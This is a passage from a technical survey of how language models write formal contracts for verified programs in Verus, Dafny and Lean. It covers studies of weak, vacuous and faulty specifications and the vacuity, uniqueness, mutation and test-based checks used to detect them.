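The largest of these studies is Wang and colleagues' *VerusEval*, from October 2026. It took 762 tasks, each with a program and a contract that Verus accepts, and used that contract as the reference. Four generation systems then wrote a contract for each task's program and the proof code to show that the program meets it. With five models and two prompt styles, this produced 13,716 files. Verus accepted 7,134 of them, and 7,081 of those included the task's program.

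Each accepted contract went through three checks for faults. The triviality check uses Verus to try to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true. The test-case check compares the contract with known inputs and outputs, and the third check compares it with the reference. Of the accepted files, 2,995 (42.3%) passed all three. At least one check flagged 53.5%, and for the remaining 4.2% some checks did not finish.

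Verus compares the generated contract with the reference by trying to prove four logical implications. P and Q are the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are those of the reference. If Verus proves all four implications, the contracts are equivalent. The last column shows how often each proof failed among the 3,765 files that this comparison flagged. The percentages add up to more than 100% because more than one proof can fail for the same file.

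| Implication | A failed proof suggests that the generated contract… | Direction | Share of flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | excludes inputs that the reference covers | Too weak | 16.2% |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | allows outputs that the reference forbids | Too weak | 46.8% |
| P ⇒ P₀ | covers inputs that the reference excludes | Too strong | 51.1% |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | forbids outputs that the reference allows | Too strong | 54.0% |

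Suppose the reference is the original contract for the maximum and the generated one lacks `m in s`. The preconditions are the same, so Verus can prove that each implies the other. It can also prove Q₀ ⇒ Q, because any output that meets all the conditions meets the remaining one. But Q ⇒ Q₀ is false, because the generated contract allows the output 8 for [3, 7, 5] and the reference does not.

#### Why a failed implication proof is not a confirmed difference

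A failed proof does not show that an implication is false. The solver may have missed a proof, as it can when it checks a program. The proof can also fail because the comparison of postconditions covers all inputs, including ones that the preconditions exclude.

For example, a model might write the postcondition `m == MaxOf(s)`, where `MaxOf` returns the maximum of a non-empty list and 0 for an empty one. For every non-empty list, this allows the same output as the original contract. For the empty list, it allows 0 while the original allows no output, so the implication Q ⇒ Q₀ is false even though no caller may pass an empty list. Wang and colleagues chose this form because it shows which clause differs, and they acknowledge that it is stricter than necessary.

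The 53.5% should therefore not be read as a rate of faulty contracts. For 44.7% of the flagged files (about 24% of all accepted files), Wang and colleagues had firmer evidence, either a test case that the contract handled wrongly or a proof that a condition was trivial. For most of the rest, the only evidence was a failed implication proof. All of these figures except those for triviality depend on the reference being right.

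Verus proved that the generated contract was at least as strong as the reference in 42.5% of the files that the comparison flagged, and at least as weak in 15.9%. The programs in the first group meet the stronger, generated contract, so either that contract requires more than the task needs or the reference requires too little.

Wang and colleagues made 943 altered contracts by changing one condition at a time in contracts equivalent to their references. Test cases exposed 391 of the 394 preconditions that had become too narrow and 334 of the 415 postconditions that had become too loose, but none of the 72 postconditions that had become stricter. Wang and colleagues kept an altered contract only if the unchanged program satisfied it. The outputs in their tests came from a reference program that presumably behaves the same way, so those outputs satisfied the stricter contracts too.

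#### Pass rates and contract quality

Passing the verifier is still some evidence of a good contract. Verus proved 46.8% of the contracts in accepted files equivalent to the reference, compared with 14.5% in files that failed only at the proof stage. But systems with higher pass rates did not always write better contracts. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus had 77.0% of its files accepted and StarVerus had 73.4%, yet 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that Verus proved always true, and which therefore constrains nothing, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

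The triviality check flagged only 104 of the 7,081 accepted files (1.5%) as having empty contracts. But in Vempaty and colleagues' rerun of the Dafny-to-Python pipeline, most accepted programs had no postcondition, so the rate of empty contracts in one pipeline is weak evidence of the rate in another.

#### Faults in the reference contracts

Wang and colleagues also used five warning signs to pick out 61 of the 762 references for review. One sign was that several models' contracts exceeded the reference in the same way. Two judges compared each of the 61 with its program, and an expert settled the final labels. They found candidate defects in 36, of which 20 lacked a guarantee, 7 contained an incorrect condition, 6 were vacuous and 3 involved the inexpressible properties.

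The 59% figure covers only the 61 references selected by warning signs meant to find suspicious ones, so it can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If all 36 defects are real, at least 4.7% of the benchmark's 762 references are faulty. The number of faulty references among the other 701 is unknown.

One of the 36 is nearly the same as the running example. The reference for finding the smallest number in an array did not require the result to be in the array. According to a comment in the file, the translation from Dafny caused the omission. All 11 accepted contracts for this task, which came from five models, included the missing condition, so the comparison had flagged them as stricter than the reference. After Wang and colleagues added the condition to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it. The last one failed only because the comparison ignores the precondition that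 the array is not empty.

### Other evidence on how common the faults are

Human readers also miss weak contracts. Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 contracts from two benchmarks. They showed that a contract was weak by finding a second program that verified against it but returned a different result. Researchers had rated 185 of the tested contracts from Misu and colleagues' data as strong, but 19 of those, about a tenth, were weak. In the other benchmark, VeriEquivBench, the labels were based on how a language model had produced each contract. In its single-procedure files, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong were weak.

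Some of those weak contracts may suit tasks with several acceptable answers. Of all 3,910 contracts, 85% were weak, but that figure does not estimate how often models write weak contracts by accident, because VeriEquivBench was built by requesting both a weak and a strong contract for each problem. Some contracts came out strong when a weak one was requested, or the reverse. Silva and colleagues read ten randomly chosen contracts that the benchmark labelled weak but they had proved strong. All ten matched their task descriptions, and in five cases the counterpart labelled strong had no postcondition.

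#### Verified programs that failed hidden tests

Vempaty and colleagues measured the effect on programs instead of contracts. They ran their own pipeline, VCG, on two sets of Rust tasks and counted a program as fully verified only if every component passed both Dafny and their binding check. On a Rust version of MBPP, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On 687 competitive-programming problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 fully verified programs (14.82%) failed them.

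A contract that is too weak could explain these failures, but so could other faults. The components may each be correct but fit together wrongly. The translation from Dafny to Rust may have changed the program's behaviour, or the code that passes test inputs to the program may have a bug. A test may have the wrong expected answer, or the program may run out of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures each cause produced, so the two percentages do not measure how often contracts were faulty.

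The tests also miss faulty contracts. On VeriContest, 1,316 fully verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 passed all four of the benchmark's checks. Two of those checks compare the contract's precondition with a reference and its postcondition with examples. Since the other 781 programs had already been verified and passed the tests, most of them probably failed because of their contracts. In those cases, the model had written a program that passed the tests and a contract that would also have accepted a wrong program.

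#### Contracts written in Lean and for VeriFast

Ye and colleagues found that models had more trouble writing a specification than writing the program. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tried, wrote correct code for 61.4% of their Lean tasks and a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for 51.0%. They tested the specifications on examples instead of proving them equivalent to the references, so they may have missed subtle faults. Models generally did worse on postconditions than on preconditions. Giving a model the reference specification helped it write the program, but giving it the reference program did little to improve its specifications and sometimes made them worse. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher.

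Fan and colleagues report a higher figure for 303 C functions. The preconditions and postconditions that models returned preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of cases, although only 31.4% of the functions verified. The task was easier in one respect because the models received a description of the behaviour, in some versions already written as formal conditions, and had to complete the rest of the specification. Even so, they changed the intended behaviour in about 8% of cases and the source code's behaviour in 9%. Locking a supplied contract would prevent changes to the intended behaviour.

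### Faults in specifications written by experts

Experts also leave clauses out of specifications. Part of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny, keeps copies of the same data on several machines and carries out clients' requests on all of them. Its specification left out the requirement to carry out each request only once. A network can deliver a request twice, and a system that didn't recognise the duplicate could withdraw $200 when the client asked for $100.

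IronFleet's program detected duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. According to Silva and colleagues, Fonseca's team discovered the omission in 2017 while studying three verified distributed systems. Fonseca's team wrote a small patch that turned off duplicate detection, and the faulty system still verified against the original specification.

According to Silva and colleagues, a project called IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass. Even CompCert, the verified C compiler, had a similar gap, because its description of PowerPC processors did not limit the size of a number that an instruction can contain.

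The clause's absence from IronFleet's specification did no harm while the developers maintained the program, because they knew it had to handle duplicates and wrote the code to do so. A model given only the specification would lack that information. If a pipeline used the model to rewrite the system, a program that carries out every duplicate could pass verification. It might well pass before one that detects duplicates, because it would need less code and a shorter proof.

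## Testing a specification for vacuity and weakness

A machine can find some of these faults without information about what the user wants. Fonseca's team tested IronFleet's specification by manually changing the program, and several tools now automate such changes. Simpler tests need only the contract, so a pipeline can run them before it samples any programs.

### Trying to prove that a contract is vacuous

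Wang and colleagues test for vacuity by giving Verus two statements to prove, where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition:

- P ≡ false, meaning that no input meets the precondition;
- Q ≡ true, meaning that every output meets the postcondition.

A proof of either statement shows that the contract is vacuous, but a failed attempt does not settle whether it is. For example, with the faulty precondition on repeated numbers, the solver may never try the same position for i and j, so the contract appears fine.

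A concrete example can show that a condition is not vacuous, often without a solver. One input that meets the precondition proves that P is not always false, and one output that violates the postcondition proves that Q is not always true. For the original maximum contract, the list [3, 7, 5] meets the precondition, and the output 8 for that list violates the postcondition.

Wang and colleagues' test of the postcondition does not assume the precondition, so a false precondition cannot make the postcondition look vacuous too. But suppose a model writes `requires |s| > 0` and, as its only postcondition, `ensures |s| > 0`. This contract constrains nothing, because the postcondition holds for every valid input whatever the program returns. The test misses it because the postcondition is false for the empty list, so Verus cannot prove that it is always true. Also trying to prove that the precondition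 implies the postcondition (P ⇒ Q) would catch this case.

Vacuity tests can find faults that a comparison with a reference contract misses. Wang and colleagues' test flagged 104 accepted files. In 17 of them, Verus also proved the contract equivalent to its reference, so the reference had the same fault.

### Checking which variables a contract mentions

A contract can be nearly empty and still pass a vacuity test. For a function that returns the maximum `m` of a list, the postcondition `m >= 0` is not vacuous, because −1 violates it, but it doesn't mention the list. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of tools for testing Dafny specifications. One of them looks for this kind of omission by checking which variables the postconditions mention, without calling the verifier.

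The tool gives its most severe warning if no postcondition depends on the input or if none constrains the output. It gives a medium warning if the postconditions constrain only part of the output, and a low one if they depend on only part of the input. The contract with only `m >= 0` would get the most severe warning, but the one with only `m in s` would get none, because it mentions both the list and the result.

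These warnings led Goldweber and colleagues to five of the ten specification bugs they found in verified systems. Only one of the five had a severe warning. The other four had medium warnings, and the researchers confirmed each bug in less than an hour. Two were in a library for encrypting data on Amazon's cloud service. Its contracts for encryption and decryption constrained only some parts of a complicated result, so an encryption procedure that returned a single zero byte for every message would have passed.

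In all five cases the existing program appeared to be correct. Goldweber and colleagues confirmed the specification bugs by writing incorrect programs that still verified. A medium warning alone does not prove a fault, because the unconstrained part of a result may not matter.

### Proving that a contract allows only one output

A more demanding test tries to prove that the contract allows only one output for each valid input, which makes it strong in the sense defined earlier. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, introduced this test for Dafny. Silva and colleagues adapted it for their tool, DafnyCert, as a small procedure that calls the original one twice. For the maximum, it would look like this:

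```
method MaxTwice(s1: seq<int>, s2: seq<int>)
  returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  requires |s1| > 0 && |s2| > 0
  requires s1 == s2
  ensures m1 == m2
{
  m1 := Max(s1);
  m2 := Max(s2);
}
```

When this procedure runs, the results are obviously equal, because the same program receives the same list twice. But when Dafny verifies a call, it uses only the contract of the called procedure and ignores its body. It therefore has to prove that the results are equal from the contract alone. For a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q, it has to prove that, for every input x and all outputs y₁ and y₂,

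P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

With the full maximum contract, the argument in Debian's test file proves that two results for the same list, m1 and m2, must be equal, because both are in the list and neither can exceed the other. Without the clause `m in s`, the contract guarantees only that no element exceeds either result. For [3, 7, 5], m1 could be 7 and m2 could be 8, so Dafny cannot prove that they are equal.

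The proof shows that there is *at most* one output. Showing that there is exactly one also requires a program that meets the contract and an input that meets the precondition. A candidate that has passed the verifier shows that every valid input has an output. To look for an impossible precondition, Silva and colleagues add `assert false` at the end of the test procedure. They reject the contract if Dafny proves this line, which it can do only if its assumptions contradict each other. As with the other vacuity tests, failing to prove the line does not show that a valid input exists.

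#### Why a strong contract can fail the test

A uniqueness proof can fail even when the contract is strong. Zeng and colleagues' version of the test calls the procedure only once. It creates an arbitrary value, assumes that it meets the contract, and tries to prove that it equals the program's result. The logic is the same, but Dafny can prove less about a value it has assumed than about one that a procedure has returned. Silva and colleagues give the example of a procedure that squares every number in an array. Its contract is strong, but the one-call test fails because Dafny can no longer determine what the assumed array contains after the call.

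One of Zeng and colleagues' examples is probably a false alarm of this kind. The procedure swaps the first and last elements of an array and leaves the others unchanged. Its contract failed their test, so they added a clause stating that the array's length does not change. But Dafny arrays have a fixed length, and the contract already specified every element.

Of the 587 contracts in Silva and colleagues' data that turned out to be strong, the two-call version proved 515 and the one-call version proved 453. Among the 72 that the two-call version missed, half the attempts ended within 3.7 seconds, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped. Dafny needed extra proof hints, which included a proof by induction in 59 cases.

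Zeng and colleagues' scores therefore understate how many contracts in older benchmarks are strong. Only 76% of the programs in Misu and colleagues' benchmark passed the one-call test. The figures for two other Dafny collections, CloverBench and DafnyBench, were 61% and 43%, although DafnyBench's contracts were never meant to be complete.

#### What one output means for selection

If a contract allows only one output for each valid input, every program that passes returns that output. Voting among the passing programs' outputs would then be pointless, because on any valid input either all of them return what the user wants or none do. The programs can still differ in speed or side effects.

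Uniqueness does not show which of these is the case. The table gives the results of both tests for several versions of the maximum contract, assuming the solver finds every proof that exists.

| Contract | Vacuity test | Uniqueness test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No fault | Proved | Right contract accepted |
| Original, without `m in s` | No fault | Not proved | Fault detected |
| Original, with the impossible condition on repeated numbers | Vacuous | Proved, from a contradiction | Fault detected |
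| Original, only for lists without negative numbers | No fault | Proved | Fault missed |
| Contract for the minimum | No fault | Proved | Fault missed |

Zeng and colleagues saw such mistakes when models wrote both the contract and the program. On their set of newly created problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of programs whose contracts passed the uniqueness test, at only 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Many of these programs solved a simpler problem than the one requested. The models are from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the uniqueness test would still accept a complete contract for the wrong problem.

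### Mutating a program to expose a weak contract

A contract is weak if it accepts two different outputs for the same valid input. A tool can look for such outputs by mutation, making small changes to a program that already passes. If a changed program, called a mutant, also passes but returns a different output for some valid input, the contract allows both outputs.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes such a tool, which makes 40 kinds of change, such as replacing < with <= or deleting a statement. Thirty come from mutation tools for other languages, and the rest are derived from corrections programmers made to Dafny code on GitHub. In one example, a procedure should return the elements two arrays share. Its contract requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every shared element to be in the result. With the `if` block that adds elements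 deleted, the procedure returns an empty list and still passes verification.

A surviving mutant suggests that a specification is weak but does not prove it, because the mutant may behave exactly like the original program. In the maximum program, changing `s[k] > m` to `s[k] >= m` only makes the program replace m with the same number when the two values are equal. This mutant passes even against the full contract, but the contract needs no repair. Amaral and colleagues ran their tool on 794 programs, examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications.

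Mutation can also miss a weak contract because a mutant has to satisfy the invariants left in its body. Suppose the contract for the maximum function ensures only `m in s`. Changing `s[k] > m` to `s[k] < m` makes the program return the minimum, which this contract allows. But Dafny rejects the mutant if the loop still contains the invariant that no earlier element exceeds `m`.

#### Mutating the specification instead

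Goldweber and colleagues leave the program unchanged and change the specification, looking for a version that is not weaker than the original but that the program still meets. Suppose a procedure doubles a positive number n, and its contract requires the result r to be at least n. Replacing ≥ with > produces a stronger contract that the program also meets. The original contract therefore allowed r = n, which the program never returns, and a person can decide whether that matters.

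Amaral and colleagues mutate the specification rather than the program because specifications are usually shorter, which leaves fewer possible changes. A verifier can also compare the strength of two logical conditions, so the tool can discard weaker or vacuous mutants before anyone looks at them. They report that the tool found two specification faults in 14 Dafny methods.

This approach can have trouble detecting missing clauses. If the maximum contract contains only `m in s`, changing `in` to `!in` gives a condition that the correct program fails. No single change of this kind would add the missing condition that no element of `s` exceeds `m`.

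### How DafnyCert proves that a contract is weak

DafnyCert combines the uniqueness test with mutation. Silva and colleagues use it to produce certificates, which are files of evidence that anyone can recheck with Dafny. DafnyCert first tries to prove that the contract is strong, and looks for a counterexample only if that proof fails.

The contract for AddMinimumRungs, the ladder procedure whose contract accepts any answer of at least zero, shows how the search works. Its inputs are the heights of the existing rungs and the greatest distance allowed between steps. The uniqueness proof fails because the contract allows every non-negative result. DafnyCert then proceeds as follows:

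1. It translates the original program into Python and generates up to 200 inputs that meet the precondition. The rung heights must be positive and strictly increasing, which random lists almost never are, so it constructs suitable lists directly.
2. It runs the original program on these inputs and records the outputs.
3. It mutates the program and runs Dafny on each mutant, using the unchanged contract. One mutant replaces the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepts it.
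4. It runs each mutant that passes on the same inputs and compares the outputs. On one ladder, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.
5. It puts both programs and the input in a certificate, then uses Dafny to check that both programs verify and that their outputs differ.

A separate validator guards against faulty or deliberately misleading certificates. It rebuilds the file from the benchmark's source and requires everything outside a few marked regions to match exactly. It also rejects assumptions and other ways to avoid a proof. Users have to trust the validator and Dafny, but not the tool or model that produced the certificate. For certificates of weakness, they also have to trust Dafny's compiler.

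#### Results on 3,910 methods

DafnyCert produced certificates for 3,570 of the 3,910 methods in Silva and colleagues' data (91.3%), including 3,055 of the 3,323 with weak contracts. For the other 340, the researchers wrote four certificates by hand and had Claude Sonnet 5 produce the rest, at $0.27 per method. The validator accepted all of them.

The certificates contradicted 638 of the benchmarks' labels, or 16.3%. Part of this disagreement arises because VeriEquivBench gives one label to a whole file, which may contain several methods. But even in single-method files, the certificates contradicted 70.2% of the "strong" labels, compared with 7.5% of the "weak" ones. The labels therefore need checking before anyone uses them to train or test a specification writer.

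#### Costs and the most useful mutations

The 3,910 methods took 58 hours of computing, an average of 53 seconds each. A typical proof that a contract was strong took 2.6 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for a typical certificate of weakness. Verifying mutants took most of the time. Each method's search was independent, so running 12 at once would cut the elapsed time to about five hours.

A pipeline could expose many weak contracts with far fewer mutants. Silva and colleagues added a mutation that replaces the whole body with default results, such as 0 or an empty list. In a sample with 431 weak contracts, this mutation alone exposed 68.7% of them while producing 0.6% of all the mutants. Adding one of the original mutations raised the share to 84.5%, with 1.4% of the mutants. DafnyCert's final 12 kinds of mutation exposed 93.7% of the weak contracts in the sample and yielded certificates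 for 91.6% of those in the rest of VeriEquivBench.

The default-result test may work less well outside VeriEquivBench, which includes incomplete contracts by design. Many of those contracts may have gaps large enough for a constant result to expose. The test would miss the gap in a contract for a maximum function that requires only `m in s`, because a program that always returns 0 fails even that incomplete contract.

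#### Models that look for wrong programs

A language model can write less mechanical alternatives. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tried to write wrong programs that met a specification for a fix to Django, a Python web framework. An earlier audit had found two such programs, both of which used information about database deletions that the real code could get only by making an extra query.

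The researchers rewrote the specification so that the modelled code could no longer read any of the database's fields and had only the information that the real code has. Added postconditions could have forbidden those two programs, but the rewrite also ruled out others that might have relied on the same fields. Unlike a mutation tool, the agent can look for this kind of loophole. But someone has to know why such a program is wrong, since its output may look correct.

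### Why mutation scores are only heuristic

Some researchers judge how much a contract constrains a program by its mutation score, the share of mutants that fail to verify. A high score is supposed to indicate a strong contract, but it also depends on how many mutants behave like the original and on whether the solver can prove the others correct.

*Spec-Harness* gives the example of a Java method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. An exact contract scores 0.94, not 1, because two mutants behave like the original. An empty contract scores 0.09, although it should reject nothing. One mutant fails because the verifier cannot prove that a value stays in range, which is unrelated to the postcondition.

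Silva and colleagues used the score as a fallback for 324 methods that DafnyCert could not certify automatically. They treated a contract as strong only if all its mutants failed. This rule classified 61 of the 72 strong contracts as weak, and 21 weak contracts as strong. Its correlation with the certified labels was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lowering the threshold to 83% would have raised the correlation to 0.70, but the researchers could choose that threshold only because they already had the labels. These methods were the hardest cases, so the score might work better on a typical contract.

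Another heuristic checks whether the proof uses every line of the program. Silva and colleagues point out that a contract can still allow several outputs even if the proof uses every line. Both heuristics can help decide which contracts to inspect first, but neither proves that a contract is strong or weak.

### Passing candidates that disagree

A pipeline that samples several programs can use them to run a stronger test of the contract. If two candidates verify against the same contract but return different outputs on a valid input, the contract allows both outputs. This test uses the two candidates as DafnyCert uses the original and the mutant, and the verifier has already checked both.

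Suppose the contract for a maximum function lacks `m in s`. One candidate starts its running maximum at `s[0]` and another at `0`, and both pass verification. They agree on [3, 7, 5], but on [−3, −1] the first returns −1 and the second returns 0. The input meets the precondition and both outputs meet the postcondition, so the contract is weak. The pipeline can detect this without having the correct answer, and can then prompt the user for it.

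The earlier sampling example gives an idea of how often this could work. On its weakly specified tasks, the model is right 20% of the time, and 60% of its right programs and 50% of its wrong ones pass. The chance that ten samples contain at least one right program that passes and at least one wrong one that passes is

1 − 0.88^10 − 0.6^10 + 0.48^10 ≈ 72%

Here 0.88 is the chance that a sample is not a correct program that passes, 0.6 that it is not a wrong one that passes, and 0.48 that it does not pass at all. If the pipeline's test inputs include one on which the correct and wrong programs give different outputs, it will detect the weak contract on at least 72% of these tasks, since two wrong programs can also disagree. If it stopped at the first program that passed, it would use fewer samples, but it would miss this disagreement and return a wrong program on about 77% of the same tasks.

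The test needs varied inputs. Ten thousand lists that all contain a positive number would not distinguish the two maximum programs, while a single all-negative list would. DafnyCert's results suggest that finding such inputs is often the main difficulty. Of the 268 weak contracts it could not certify, DafnyCert found no valid input for 107, and for another 145 it found valid inputs but none on which a mutant differed from the original.

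Agreement also proves little, because the candidates may all misread the request in the same way or, as in Astrogator's file-copying task, all be wrong.

The comparison also requires a shared contract. If each response contains its own contract and program, two programs may disagree because they meet different contracts. Such a disagreement suggests that the request is ambiguous, but it does not prove that either contract is weak. The pipeline could check both programs against each contract and compare their outputs only if both pass the same one.

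#### Using candidates that failed verification

This test does not need a complete proof. Two different outputs that meet the contract on the same valid input show that the contract is weak, and if the contract can run as ordinary code, a script can check them directly. Suppose the candidate that starts from `0` fails verification only because it lacks an invariant. For [−3, −1] it returns 0, which meets the incomplete maximum contract because neither element exceeds 0. A passing candidate returns −1 for the same input, and the two outputs together prove the contract weak. The pipeline can therefore use candidates that failed verification, which it would otherwise discard.

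This works only for conditions that a computer can evaluate. A computer can easily check that no element of a short list exceeds m, but it may be unable to evaluate a condition on all integers. Property-based testing, which checks a property on many generated inputs instead of proving it, has the same limit. Feng and Sergey's blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of PBT for Validating Formal Specifications* (Proofs and Intuitions, 2026) reports that property-based testing helped find underspecification in 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation. The specifications were for Lean programs, so such tests are useful beyond Dafny, even in a language built for full proofs.

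### Tasks with more than one acceptable output

A correct contract can fail the uniqueness test when a task has several acceptable outputs. For example, if the task is to find the position of the largest number in [7, 7], both positions are acceptable, and a contract that rightly allows both will fail the test.

Someone who knows which differences matter can relax the test. For this task, the test would be to prove s[i] = s[j] instead of i = j, since positions i and j can differ as long as they hold equal elements. This would accept both positions for [7, 7] but still expose a contract that allows the position of the 3 in [3, 7, 5]. The new condition becomes part of the specification of what the user wants, and it can be wrong too.

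Specifications for randomised programs, which Silva and colleagues exclude, are harder to test because the same program may give different outputs for the same input. A contract for shuffling a list might require the result to contain the same numbers as the input. It has to allow many outputs, but it also accepts a program that never changes the order. Neither the uniqueness test nor a comparison of individual outputs can detect that the contract lacks a requirement for how often each order should occur.

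## Checking a specification against what the user meant

The contract for the minimum passes both the vacuity test and the uniqueness test, even if the user wanted the maximum. To catch this mistake, a pipeline needs evidence of what the user wants, such as an example, a description or an answer to a question. Lahiri calls translating a user's wishes into checkable specifications "intent formalization". He regards the user as the only authority on whether the specification is right, so all other evidence is a substitute for asking the user. Such evidence is weaker if it comes from the model that wrote the contract, because it may contain the same mistake.

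### Running a contract on right and wrong answers

A contract for the maximum of a list should accept the output 7 for [3, 7, 5] and reject the output 8. If the contract mistakenly describes the minimum, it rejects 7, so one correct output is enough to reveal the error. A contract that is only too weak accepts every correct output, so the test must include incorrect outputs too.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, describe a tool called Post2Exe that runs a postcondition on both kinds of answer. Their benchmark has 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a Verus contract and a Rust program that the contest site has accepted. For the maximum, the procedure would go as follows:

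1. A model writes a program that generates inputs, together with a proof that every input meets the precondition. Suppose it generates [3, 7, 5] and [−3, −1].
2. The accepted program supplies the right outputs, 7 and −1.
3. A model writes five subtly faulty versions of the accepted program. One might start from 0 and return 0 for [−3, −1]. A mutation tool makes further faulty versions, one of which might return 3 for [3, 7, 5]. A script also alters right outputs directly, for example from 7 to 8. The target is ten wrong outputs for every right one.
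4. Post2Exe translates the postcondition into ordinary Rust code. `m in s` becomes a search through the list, and the condition on every element becomes a loop.
5. The translated postcondition runs on every pair of input and output. It should be true for the right outputs and false for the wrong ones.

The table shows the result for the full contract and for two incomplete versions.

| Input and output | Full contract | Without `m in s` | Only `m in s` |
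|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 7, 5], 7 (right) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [3, 7, 5], 8 (wrong) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 7, 5], 3 (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| [−3, −1], 0 (wrong) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Whether this check exposes a weak contract depends on which wrong answers it tries. The script's fixed changes to a number include adding or subtracting 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, changing its sign, doubling it, halving it and replacing it with 0. For the list [30, 70, 50], none of these turns 70 into 30 or 50. A contract with only `m in s` would therefore reject all of the altered outputs and look complete, although it allows both of those wrong answers. Testing it with the output of a faulty program that returns the first element, 30, would reveal the gap. Lahiri proposes scoring a contract by the share of altered outputs it rejects, and notes that the alterations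 need to resemble mistakes that people and models make.

An altered output can also be correct. If the task is to find the position of the largest number in [7, 7], the accepted program might return 0 and a mutant might return 1, and both are right. A test suite that labelled 1 as wrong would make a good contract look faulty. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the September 2026 version of the benchmark set aside 61 problems whose outputs need a special checking program, and these had no test suites.

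Post2Exe also cannot translate every postcondition. It translated 854 of the 1,006, and the rest contained conditions that a program cannot check case by case, such as a statement about all integers. On LeetCode, it failed on 5.3% of the easy problems and 18.0% of the hard ones, so users are more likely to be without a translation when the contract is hard to read.

Preconditions need a separate check. To evaluate a model-written contract, Xie and colleagues have GPT-5.5 try to prove that the contract's precondition and the reference precondition imply each other. If the proof still fails after five rounds of repair, experts compare the two preconditions by hand.

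Vempaty and colleagues used Post2Exe and this comparison as their two contract checks, and found that only 535 of VCG's 1,316 verified, test-passing programs passed every check. All of VCG's components had already passed a check against the examples in the problem description, so a few visible examples were not enough to catch these failures.

### Faults that expert reviewers missed

Expert reviewers missed incomplete postconditions in Xie and colleagues' own contracts. A coding agent drafted most of the contracts, and at least two experts reviewed each problem independently, spending about seven minutes on it. Their review led to 45 corrections. Post2Exe then found incomplete postconditions in another 60 problems, 7% of those it could run on.

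One of these contracts was for a task that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. It did not require each position to be −1 or non-negative, and it accepted [−9, −8].

Two reviewers rechecked the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate and found 13 more that were incomplete. Ten of these were among the 21 on which the reviewers initially disagreed. Reviewers also disagreed on 13 of the 1,006 preconditions. All 13 needed correction, as did only one of the others. Disagreement was therefore a good sign of a fault, but agreement is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many faults both reviewers missed.

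A one-way implication is particularly easy to miss. One contest problem asks how many of each of two kinds of burger will use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices. The original contract stated that if the program returns two numbers, a solution must exist. It did not state the reverse, so a program could return an empty list when there was a solution and still satisfy the contract.

Lahiri describes the same mistake in a GPT-4 contract that expert reviewers had labelled strong. The contract was for finding the elements that two arrays share, as in *MutDafny*'s example, and it accepted an empty result. Across the full set of contracts, automatic tests found problems that the human labelling had missed. Three contracts had wrong labels, and copy-and-paste errors had made two others inconsistent.

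### Models that write better programs than contracts

The benchmark also allows a comparison between a model's programs and its contracts for the same problems. The table gives single-attempt success rates for three models that were current in spring 2026.

| Model | Program from the description | Contract from the description | Program from the contract | Program from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
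| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 80.6% | 89.9% |

On these problems, the contract is far more likely to be wrong than the program. If a pipeline has a model write both and then discards programs that fail the contract, many of the discarded programs will be right. Verification may even make the results worse overall. About 85% of VCG's fully verified programs passed the hidden tests on the benchmark's LeetCode problems, while the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 95% of the time when it wrote Rust directly from the description. The comparison is rough, because the 95% figure covers more problems and VCG translates its programs from Dafny, which can introduce other faults.

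Adding the correct contract to the description made all three models worse at writing the program (last two columns). Xie and colleagues think this is because models have seen few examples of contracts paired with code. A common error was to copy number types that exist only in Verus's specification language into the program, which then did not compile. These results favour hiding the specification from the model, as Astrogator does, wherever the verifier allows it.

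Models write better contracts when they can test a draft. In *Verus-SpecGym*, models worked as agents with access to Verus and a tool that ran the draft on sample tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the 581 tasks, whereas it wrote the right contract for 22.6% of Xie and colleagues' problems. The problems and the grading differ, so the tools may explain only part of the gap. Other frontier models solved between 51.1% and 57.8% of the *Verus-SpecGym* tasks, and open-source models solved at most 25.5%.

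### Proving an example from the contract

Dafny can check an example without running any code. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, keep test cases in the same file as the program. For the maximum, a test would look like this:

```
method TestMax() {
  var m := Max([3, 7, 5]);
  assert m == 7;
}
```

As in the uniqueness test, Dafny ignores the body of `Max` when it verifies the call, so it has to derive m = 7 from the contract alone. Without `m in s`, the contract guarantees only that m is at least 7, so the proof fails. A successful proof rules out every wrong output for this list, whereas Post2Exe rules out only the wrong outputs in its suite. But the proof can also fail for a good contract, for example if Dafny needs a hint that the element at position 1 is 7. More than half of the programs in the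 study needed hints of some kind, especially in the tests.

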